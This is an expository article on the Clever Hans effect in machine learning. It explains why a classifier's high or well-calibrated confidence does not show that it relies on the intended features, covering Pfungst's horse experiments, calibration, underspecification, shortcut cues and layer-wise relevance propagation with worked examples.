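# Why a model's high confidence does not show that it relies on the right features

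## Prediction scores, features and what users expect

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic. Machine-learning researchers speak of a Clever Hans effect when a model makes correct predictions from cues unrelated to its task. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, mention an image classifier that recognised horses by the copyright watermark on the photographs. Such a model can do well on its tests and assign a high probability to its answers, so its results look just like those of a model that recognises the animal. The people who investigated the horse in 1904 had the same difficulty, and their work already contains most of the distinctions that matter for models.

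### The horse and his questioners

Hans was a horse owned by von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had taught him for four years and showed him daily, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He also gave calendar dates, spelled out words using a numbered table of letters, and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none. Fraud was also unlikely because Hans answered other people when von Osten was not there.

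Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, describes the experiments that settled the matter, which he ran that autumn with the Berlin psychologist Carl Stumpf. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one series, he showed Hans number cards that only the horse could see. In another, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst mixed these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame failures on a tired or uncooperative horse. When Hans was shown an 8 that von Osten had not seen, he tapped 14, but he tapped 8 once von Osten knew the card.

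Pfungst then varied whether the horse could see the questioner. He fitted Hans with large blinders, 15 centimetres square, and the questioner set a problem from one side, where Hans could hear him but not see him. The questioner then stepped forward into view and set the same problem again. Hans wore the blinders both times, so discomfort cannot explain the difference in his answers.

| Condition | Correct when it held | Correct when it did not |
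|---|---|---|
| Questioner knows the number on the card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Questioner knows the sum | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Horse sees the questioner | 89% of 56 | 2 of 35 |

In another 11 trials with the large blinders, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peeked, so he counted them separately. With a smaller pair of blinders, 39 of 108 trials were doubtful in this way, and Hans was right in 72% of them. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which the horse had not seen the questioner. By that count, Hans would have seemed to be right about half the time without seeing anyone, suggesting that he needed no visible sign.

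The sign was a movement of the questioner's head. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst confirmed the finding by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and got 14 as the answer. All 26 tests of this kind gave the same result.

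Hans's taps carried information about the sum, but that information came from the questioner, not from any adding by the horse. His admirers had confused three questions: whether an answer is right, how sure the answerer is, and what the answer is based on. Under ordinary conditions Hans was right about nine times in ten. He also looked sure of himself, sometimes adding an energetic tap with his left foot after the final one, as if to underline the result. Pfungst found that the extra tap came when the questioner had not quite straightened up, and errors still occurred. The exhibitions could hardly show what the answers were based on, because the questioner usually knew the answer and stood in plain view. When somebody asked without knowing the answer and Hans failed, people explained that the horse had lost respect for an ignorant questioner.

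### From an image to a probability

An image classifier takes in numbers and puts out numbers. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced a classifier called VGG-16. It is long outdated but simple enough to follow, and researchers who study explanations have often used it. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers.

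The first layer slides small three-by-three-pixel filters over the image. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Each of the next twelve layers does the same to the results of the layer before it. Five pooling steps along the way shrink the grid by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. Two further layers then reduce the result to 4,096 numbers, and a last layer turns these into 1,000 class scores, one for each kind of object the network can name. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's roughly 138 million weights, without any hand-written rule for recognising a horse, so that the correct label of each training image gets a higher probability.

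A *representation* is the list of numbers into which a network has turned an input before it makes any decision, such as the output of the last filter layers or the 4,096 numbers near the end. The class scores come after it. They can be any size, positive or negative, and a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score of class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, then

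$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax function turns a network's scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score, which makes every term positive, and divides by the sum, which makes the terms add up to one. If a network with only three classes gives an image the scores 4 for horse, 2 for cow and 1 for dog, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and its *confidence* is that probability, here 0.84. Because the softmax compares only the listed classes, even a photograph of a teapot would get probabilities for horse, cow and dog that add up to one.

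### Whether the answer is right, and how sure the model is

*Accuracy* is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the correct class. Accuracy on the training images means little, because a large network can more or less memorise them, so researchers measure it on held-out data, which played no part in training. The competition data behind VGG-16 comprised 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes splitting one collection at random as the common practice. The held-out images are then new to the network, but they come from the same sources as the training images and share any quirks of those sources.

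Confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, and *calibration* is the name for that match. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

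Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, in other words, 80 should be right. To measure how far a model falls short, one sorts its $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps with more weight on the fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

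Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the calibration of a whole set of predictions, because a single prediction has no calibration of its own. The best ECE is zero.

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of that time were overconfident, but this is no longer generally true. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner tested newer image models in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) and found them underconfident on images like those in their training data. One model, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094. Temperature scaling, a simple correction, reduced the error to 0.016.

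That correction shows that a network's confidence can change while the rest of its processing stays the same. Temperature scaling divides all the class scores by one fixed number before the softmax. Dividing the earlier horse, cow and dog scores by 2 gives a confidence of 0.63 instead of 0.84, and dividing them by one half gives 0.98. The answer is "horse" every time, and the network processes the image in exactly the same way. Temperature scaling therefore made ConvNeXt much better calibrated without changing what its decisions were based on.

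The gain also depends on the data. When Hekler and colleagues heavily corrupted the images, for example with noise or blur, temperature scaling made the calibration of another model, EVA, worse than it was without correction.

### Scores for pairs of inputs

Many systems never name a class. A search engine for images, or a historian's tool for finding related pages in old books, needs to know how alike two inputs are. The usual method is to run both through the same network and compare their representations. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, did this with VGG-16. They cut the network off just before its classifying layers and took the dot product of the two lists of numbers. With $\phi_m(x)$ for the $m$-th number in the representation of input $x$, the *similarity score* is

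$$s(x, x') = \sum_{m} \phi_m(x)\,\phi_m(x')$$

A position in the list adds to the score only if both inputs have a number other than zero there. The lists (3, 0, 4) and (6, 0, 8) have a dot product of 50, while (3, 0, 4) and (0, 5, 0) have one of zero. Since large numbers inflate the dot product, many systems use the cosine instead, which divides it by the lengths of both lists:

$$\cos(x, x') = \frac{s(x, x')}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert \, \lVert \phi(x') \rVert}$$

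The cosine of (3, 0, 4) and (6, 0, 8) is 50 / (5 × 10), or exactly 1. The second list is the first one doubled, and doubling a list does not change the cosine.

How much a cosine means depends on how the model learned its representations. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed that it can be arbitrary for some simple linear models. Suppose a recommendation model predicts a person's taste from the dot product of a vector for the person and a vector for the film. Multiplying one coordinate by ten in every person's vector and dividing the same coordinate by ten in every film's vector leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosine between two films. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts this result but limits it to models trained on dot products of vectors of any length, which seems right. If training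 already scales every vector to length one, this rescaling is no longer possible and the cosine is well defined. Even then, a cosine of 0.9 does not mean a 90% probability. A similarity score can be calibrated only once someone ties it to an outcome that can be right or wrong, such as whether two photographs show the same person.

A *prediction score* is any number that a model outputs for an input, such as a class score, probability, similarity score or anomaly score. An anomaly score measures how unusual an input is, for instance a part on a production line.

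### Features, cues and expectations

None of these numbers identifies a property of the input. A *feature* is anything about an input that could affect the output, from the value of a single pixel to the colour of a bird's wing. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The task is to judge by the bird, but waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label quite well. The background is a *task-irrelevant cue*, a property that correlates with the right answer in the available data but is not part of the task.

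Some of these cues reflect real patterns, such as waterbirds spending their time near water. Others come from how people collected the data. If the only photographer who signs pictures happens to photograph waterbirds, the signature becomes a cue too. Neither kind of cue does harm just by being in the data. A Clever Hans effect requires that the model use the cue and that its predictions be correct because of it.

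What counts as irrelevant depends on the task. The survey points out that if the aim were to sort the same photographs by habitat, a model should rely on the water rather than the bird. Eberle and colleagues, who worked with scanned astronomical tables from early printed textbooks, had to specify whether numbers, style or layout should count before they could judge a similarity score. They wanted the numbers, so the printed borders were irrelevant to them, though a historian of printing might well want the borders.

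A *user expectation* is the set of features that a person who knows the task thinks a sound decision should rest on. It is a judgement about the task, so inspecting the model or the data will not reveal it. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution depends on who is judging, though people often have clear expectations. They add that matching how humans decide is not always the goal. In medicine, one may want a model to outperform people, and a feature that no doctor would have named could then be a good one. Experts have sometimes revised their expectations after seeing which features a model used.

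People can also be wrong about which cue is at work. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. They were actually using the smell of the paint. Stumpf admitted to a similar mistake about the horse Hans. He had expected any unintended signals from the questioners to be some kind of whisper, because he could not believe that a horse would notice movements too small for a circus manager to catch. His mistake did little harm, because the trials with a questioner who did not know the answer would have exposed a whisper as well as a nod.

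## Why a high score does not identify the features behind it

When two features always occur together in the data, a model can use either one and produce the same scores.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose a classifier has to tell whether a photograph shows a horse, and half of the photographs do. Let $s$ be 1 if the photograph contains a horse-like shape and 0 otherwise, and let $t$ be 1 if it has a watermark and 0 otherwise. In the available data, $s$ and $t$ always agree. The correct label matches them in 95.3% of the photographs where both are 1, and in 95.3% of those where both are 0. The exceptions are photographs such as one of a donkey, or one of a horse almost hidden by a fence.

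With only two classes, the softmax depends on a single number, the difference between the two class scores. This number is the *logit* $z$, and the probability of "horse" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Model A uses only the shape and model B uses only the watermark:

$$z_A = 6s - 3 \qquad\qquad z_B = 6t - 3$$

For a photograph with $s = 1$, model A has a logit of 3 and gives "horse" a probability of 0.953. With $s = 0$, the logit is −3 and the probability is 0.047, so the model's confidence in "no horse" is 95.3%. Model B computes its logit in the same way, but from $t$. Since $t$ equals $s$ in every photograph, the two models give every photograph the same score.

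Both models are therefore right 95.3% of the time with a confidence of 95.3%, so both are perfectly calibrated. They also have the same *loss*, the quantity that training reduces. The usual loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct label. Here it is 0.191. No model that sees only $s$ and $t$ can have a lower loss on these data, so more training would not change either model.

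Suppose we now apply both models to a new collection in which the watermark is unrelated to the label but the shape is as informative as before.

| Data | Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark and shape agree | A or B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0 | 0.191 |
| Watermark unrelated to label | A (shape) | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0 | 0.191 |
| Watermark unrelated to label | B (watermark) | 50% | 95.3% | 0.453 | 1.549 |

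Model B's confidence has not changed, but its loss is now higher than 0.693, the loss of a model that always gives each class a probability of 50%.

A and B are only two of infinitely many models that produce the same scores on the original data, since $z = 6(\lambda s + (1-\lambda)t) - 3$ does so for any $\lambda$. Testing on more photographs of the same kind, even a million, would not help, because all these models would still produce the same scores. Only photographs in which the shape and the watermark disagree can separate the models, and a few may not be enough. If the shape and the watermark disagree in 10 of 1,000 test photographs, model B has an accuracy of 94.4% instead of 95.3%, a drop too small to cause concern.

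### Many models fit the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. A test on such data supports a claim about average performance on future data of that kind, but it cannot distinguish between classifiers like the two that Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Both did excellently on the test set, although one relied on a source tag in the horse photographs.

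The problem also occurs in models that are not neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks. In the standard model, early infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. Both can fit the early counts equally well, so a good fit does not show which disease is spreading, even though about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5% at the peak of the second.

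To see whether image classifiers behave like this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. On ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train VGG-16, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

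That experiment shows that equally accurate networks differ inside, but it does not link the difference to any particular cue. Another of their experiments links such a difference to gender. They trained the language model BERT five times from different seeds, then adapted each version 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, every model's scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether the models scored "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between these results and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others. Changing the seed therefore changed how much gender affected a model's similarity scores, and the standard test did not reveal this.

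Choosing better among equally accurate models would not fix some failures. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. A doctor may know things about the patient that the photograph does not show. In that case, the ink carries information that the skin does not, and the most accurate model on those data has to use the ink. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a sound model with the same accuracy exists, but nothing in the procedure selects it.

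### Why the easier feature tends to win

Training can make a model rely much more on one feature than another, even when the data don't determine which to use. Suppose the horse classifier starts with all its weights at zero, and gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts them in small steps. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature. If $s$ and $t$ are on the same scale, they end up with equal weights and the logit is $3s + 3t - 3$.

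Suppose instead that the watermark produces a signal twice as strong as the shape, so that the network receives $2t$ where it receives $s$. The watermark's weight then grows twice as fast, and it multiplies a signal that is already twice as large. The watermark ends up contributing four times as much as the shape:

$$z = 1.2s + 4.8t - 3$$

The scores on the original data are unchanged. But because the watermark's signal is twice as strong as the other feature's, it determines the answer whenever the two disagree. The logit is then 1.8 or −1.8, which gives a confidence of 86%.

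Real networks are more complicated, but their tendency to rely on shortcuts is well documented. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists several reasons for it. Labels specify the answer but not how to reach it, so a model can fit the training data with an easy cue as well as with a hard one. A cue can also be less noisy than the relevant feature and so predict the label better. And a very large network can memorise the few training examples that lack the cue, which removes the pressure to learn anything else. The survey adds that models sometimes rely on a cue that is no easier to learn than the relevant feature, so simplicity does not fully explain the tendency.

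*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that training prioritizes a spurious feature in a simple case where the label depends on whether two inputs differ. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data to find where in a network the damage happens. Early layers mostly added information about the spurious cue, while later layers mostly lost information about the relevant features. No single layer was responsible, and the pattern varied between datasets and architectures.

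### Features chosen before the task exists

Many image systems now start from a pretrained model, so part of the choice between features happens before anyone has defined the task. Image-text models such as CLIP learn from photographs and captions collected from the web. Training pulls the representation of each photograph towards that of its caption, which rewards any feature that tends to occur with the caption's words, including the background and nearby objects. People then classify new photographs by taking the cosine between each photograph's representation and those of phrases such as "a photo of a truck", without further training that could correct the representation for the task.

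Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 of these models. One of their tests uses composite pictures of city cars and country cars. Each car stands against an urban or rural background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow, which gives eight combinations. The researchers recorded each model's accuracy on its worst combination. Three models with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet came out very differently:

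| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Worst-combination accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-SO400M-14-SigLIP-384 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| ViT-bigG-14-worldwide-378 | 83.0% | 31.2% |
| ViT-gopt-16-SigLIP2-384 | 85.0% | 73.6% |

There are only two kinds of car, so guessing would be right half the time. The model that scored 31.2% on its worst combination therefore did worse than guessing there, even though it was a strong classifier by the usual measure.

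Larger models did not reliably do better. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the worst combination. That loss is an average over results that rose about as often as they fell, so it is weak evidence that size does harm, but it also gives no reason to expect that size will solve the problem. The training data mattered more. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on the worst combination, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Those averages cover different sets of models, but in comparisons between otherwise matched models, the ones trained on filtered data also did better.

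### High confidence without a recognisable object

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that a network can be as confident about an image containing no object as about an ordinary photograph. They generated images by a process modelled on evolution. A program altered images at random, ran them through a network, and kept an altered image whenever the network gave it a higher confidence for some class than it had given any earlier image. The researchers had hoped that this would produce recognisable pictures.

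Their main network was AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When the program altered pixels one by one, the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was only 21.59%, but for 45 classes the program had found an image with at least 99% confidence. The program also evolved small formulas that turn a pixel's position into a colour, which produces repeating patterns. After 5,000 rounds the median confidence for these images was 88.11%, about the same as for natural photographs, although people could not have named the objects. With a simpler network that recognises handwritten digits, both methods reached 99.99% confidence.

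The patterns contained features of the predicted classes. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A classifier needs only features that separate one class from the others, so it can be very confident about an image that has those features and nothing else of the object. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the confidence a little, which suggests that the extra copies counted as extra evidence.

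One possible remedy is to train the network to put such images in a class of their own. For the ImageNet network, this cut the median confidence of newly bred images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned the look of the generating program's images, and it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of program into the new class. For the digit network, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. Averaging three different networks did not prevent the effect either. The program still found images that the average classified with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

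Nguyen and colleagues optimised their images to get high scores, and nobody would meet such images by accident. Their result is therefore weak evidence of which features a network uses on an ordinary photograph. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) came closer to answering that question in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, by covering up some pixels in real photographs and leaving the rest unchanged.

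The experiments mainly used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, a program repeatedly covered the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least. It then uncovered pixels in the reverse order until the confidence was back above 99%. The visible pixels were then enough for the network's answer. On average they made up between 2% and 3% of the photograph, and they looked like scattered dots.

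The researchers also kept only 5% of the pixels in each photograph. One network, ResNet18, classified 94.8% of these reduced photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% of the complete ones, and its average confidence was slightly higher on the reduced ones. With a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than chance. Four people who classified 100 of the reduced photographs got 19.2% right, when guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of a photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence. For a picture of a pizza, many of those pixels were on the edge of the plate and the table.

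New networks trained only on the 5% remnants reached about 95% accuracy on other remnants, and Carter and colleagues concluded that the remaining pixels form real statistical patterns in the collection. But the program had chosen those pixels by using the original network's prediction, which was nearly always right, so the choice of pixels may have carried the label into the new training data. The evidence is firmer that the remnants are sufficient for the original network's confidence, though this does not prove that the network ignores everything else when given the whole photograph.

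The dots also differed between networks. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different starting point, classified only 25.8% of the first one's remnants correctly, even though the two networks gave similar answers on complete photographs. This is what one would expect if the data do not determine which features a network uses.

### Whether better confidence estimates would solve the problem

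Good calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence will be low when its evidence is poor, so the problem may not be limited to old, overconfident networks. Model B was perfectly calibrated on the original data, so there was nothing to correct. Recalibrating it on the new collection would lower its confidence to 50% for every photograph. That confidence would be accurate, but the model would still use the watermark, and the recalibration would require labelled data in which the watermark no longer predicted the label.

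D'Amour and colleagues compared two classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the seed for the last stage of training. The classifiers' calibration was nearly identical on images from the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on a fifth type. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce ResNet18's calibration error from 2.5% to 1.0%, but the share of pixels needed for 99% confidence rose only from 2.5% to 3.5%. For another network, VGG16, the share rose from 2.2% to 8.3%, but the number of photographs that reached 99% confidence fell from 9,048 to 23. Calibration made very high confidence rare, but the sets of pixels that still produced it were not recognisable.

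Ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models, are more promising because disagreement among the models serves as a measure of uncertainty. Model A and model B would disagree on any photograph in which the shape and watermark point to different classes, but several copies of model B would agree with full confidence. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) saw both outcomes in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*. They trained groups of three networks on handwritten digits with an added colour cue for each class, then showed them zeros, a digit absent from the training data. When the cue was a tint over the whole image, each network was nearly certain, but they chose different classes. When it was a single coloured pixel present in every training image, the networks began to agree again later in training. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement may only mean that all the networks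 found the same cue.

The cue can sometimes have a detectable effect on a model's confidence. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model became more overconfident after training on deliberately biased data than on clean data. Detecting this difference requires a clean version of the data for comparison, which people rarely have.

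Relying on uncertainty can even keep the problem hidden. In *active learning*, a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows this happening when the model has learned a task-irrelevant cue. The model is confident about a large group of wrong answers, so the procedure never selects those examples for labeling. It selects uncertain examples that the model already gets right, and the model learns little from their labels. Bayesian logistic regression, which represents uncertainty about the model's own weights, had the same problem.

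Language models have a similar weakness. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-5, factual questions. They measured how often the names in each question and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The stronger this association, the higher the models rated their own confidence and the more often they repeated the same answer over ten attempts. Some of this is reasonable, since familiar associations are often correct. But the researchers also tested several ways of detecting wrong answers on two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, including methods that read the model's internal activity. All of these methods got worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance for the strongest associations.

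Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, especially if their training data separate the features better. Making a model larger or better calibrated would not by itself remove the ambiguity, because the two-model example does not depend on how a model is built.

Calibration can still help to repair a model once somebody knows the cue it relies on. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied classifiers that look for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a drain, so a visible drain predicts the disease but is not a sign of it. In the training data, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. If both groups are equally large, a classifier could use only the drain, give patients who have one a 75% probability of a collapsed lung and everyone else 25%, and be perfectly calibrated.

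An ordinarily trained network relied heavily on chest drains. Kina and Petersen measured how often it gave a patient with a collapsed lung a higher score than a patient without one, where 0.5 is chance. When only the ill patients had drains, the result was 0.995. When only the healthy patients had them, it was 0.23, so the network usually ranked the healthy patient as more likely to be ill. Classifiers built on recent pretrained medical models did better overall, but one was still overconfident for patients with drains and underconfident for the rest.

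The researchers then recalibrated the scores of patients with and without drains separately, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. For the imaginary classifier that uses only the drain, this would turn every 75% and every 25% into 50%, so its scores would no longer distinguish between patients. The real network reached 0.73 in both comparisons, so its representation still held information about the lungs, though the exact figure is uncertain because the test set had only 100 X-rays. But the method only works if someone has already found the cue and knows, for each new patient, whether the X-ray shows a drain.

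## How relevance analysis traces a score back to the input

Researchers can look for cues that nobody knows about yet by working out how much each part of an input contributed to a score. Anyone who has the network can read every number in the calculation, but a network like VGG-16 performs so many multiplications that a list of them would explain nothing to a person. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, condenses the calculation into one number for each part of the input, called its *relevance score*. The relevance scores of an image's pixels form a *heatmap*.

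### Dividing a score among the inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) first runs the network as usual and records the output of every neuron. It then works backwards from the score, dividing it among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to how much each contributed. It divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the next layer down in the same way, and continues until it reaches the pixels. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which all the current that flows into a junction also flows out.

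Take a network with two inputs, a horse-like shape of strength 1 and a watermark of strength 2. It has two hidden neurons, and its output is their sum:

$$h_1 = \text{shape} + 0.5 \cdot \text{watermark} = 2 \qquad h_2 = 1.5 \cdot \text{watermark} = 3 \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 = 5$$

LRP works backwards from the output. $h_1$ supplied 2 of the 5 units and $h_2$ supplied 3, so their relevance scores are 2 and 3. Half of $h_1$ came from the shape and half from the watermark, which gives each of them 1 unit. All 3 units of $h_2$ came from the watermark. The shape therefore has a relevance of 1 and the watermark a relevance of 4. A network that multiplied the shape by 5 and ignored the watermark would also output 5 here, but LRP would assign all 5 units to the shape.

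In general, let $a_j$ be the output of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ the weight with which it enters neuron $k$ in the layer above, and $R_k$ the relevance that $k$ has already received. The basic rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}} \, R_k$$

The fraction is $j$'s share of the total input to $k$. If a neuron's total was negative, it output zero, so it contributed nothing and gets no relevance. In a pooling step, the neuron with the largest value in its block gets all the relevance.

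For each neuron $k$ the shares add up to one, so the layer below receives exactly as much relevance as $k$ had. *Conservation* is the name for this property. If it holds at every layer, the relevance scores of the pixels add up to the score itself:

$$\sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k = \dots = f(x)$$

LRP conserves relevance exactly only if the network has zero *biases*, the constants that neurons add to their totals whatever the input. Of the two horse classifiers, model A computes $6s - 3$ from the shape and model B computes $6t - 3$ from the watermark, so both give a score of 3 to a photograph with both features. LRP assigns 6 to the shape in model A, 6 to the watermark in model B, and −3 to the bias in both. The inputs' relevance therefore adds up to 6 instead of the score of 3, but LRP still distinguishes two models that no test on the original data could.

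For a photograph with neither feature, both models output −3, all of it from the bias. The heatmap is blank, even though model B's answer was "no horse" because the watermark was missing. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, note that conservation still holds if the bias is counted as an extra neuron with no connection to the input. The bias's share can also be spread evenly over the inputs, but then pixels receive relevance for a contribution they did not make.

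Relevance can be negative for ordinary features too. In an example from the 2020 review, a small network predicted low strength for a concrete sample. The sample's low cement content and young age counted towards that prediction, while its large amount of blast furnace slag counted against it.

Researchers usually start the trace from a class score rather than the class probability, which also depends on the scores of all the other classes. A heatmap for "horse" then shows what raised or lowered the horse score. It may include features, such as grass, that raised the cow score just as much. To find out why the network chose "horse" over "cow", researchers start from the difference between the two scores.

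### Why there is more than one rule

The basic rule can produce very large relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two neurons contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron above them, which has a relevance of 1. The contributions total 0.1, so the rule assigns the two neurons relevances of 30 and −29. These still add up to 1, but they would make everything else in the heatmap hard to see.

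The *epsilon rule* adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. With a constant of 0.1, the two neurons get 15 and −14.5, and half of the relevance disappears. The *gamma rule* conserves relevance and gives extra weight to positive contributions:

$$c_{jk} = a_j w_{jk} + \gamma \, a_j w_{jk}^+ \qquad\qquad R_j = \sum_k \frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} c_{j'k}} \, R_k$$

Here $c_{jk}$ is the adjusted contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, and $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the contribution of 3 counts as 3.75, and the two neurons get about 4.4 and −3.4. With $\gamma = 0$, the formula reduces to the basic rule.

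Researchers often combine several rules in one network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma rule in the middle and a special rule for the pixels. The basic rule multiplies each input by its weight, so a pixel with a value of zero gets no relevance, even if the network responds to that pixel being dark. The special rule avoids this by measuring each pixel from the ends of its permitted range. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), such combinations describe a model's behaviour more faithfully than any single rule.

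The same work warns that some rules can assign relevance to a feature that has no effect on the output. For example, suppose a small network computes $h_1$ as shape plus watermark and $h_2$ as the watermark alone, then outputs $h_1 - h_2$. The watermark cancels out, so changing it never changes the score. If both inputs are 1, the basic rule correctly assigns 1 to the shape and 0 to the watermark. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ counts the positive contribution from $h_1$ double, so it assigns 2/3 to the shape and 1/3 to the watermark. The rule itself can therefore cause a heatmap to highlight a feature that doesn't affect the score, which is one reason to check the heatmap by deleting the highlighted pixels and running the network again.

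### Gradients, occlusion and surrogate models

The *gradient* measures how much a score would change if an input changed very slightly. In the network with the output of 5, it is 1 for the shape and 2 for the watermark. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 1 and 4, the same values as LRP. The basic LRP rule is equivalent to gradient times input in any network built from the layers described so far, again ignoring biases.

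Gradients become erratic in deep networks. The 2020 review shows this with VGG-16 and consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The score for "barbell" changes smoothly from frame to frame, but its gradient changes abruptly, so an explanation built on the gradient would too. The gamma rule has a smoothing effect at every layer and needs only one backward pass. *Integrated gradients*, another remedy, adds up the gradients at many points between a reference image, often a black one, and the real image. It takes more runs, and its result depends on the reference.

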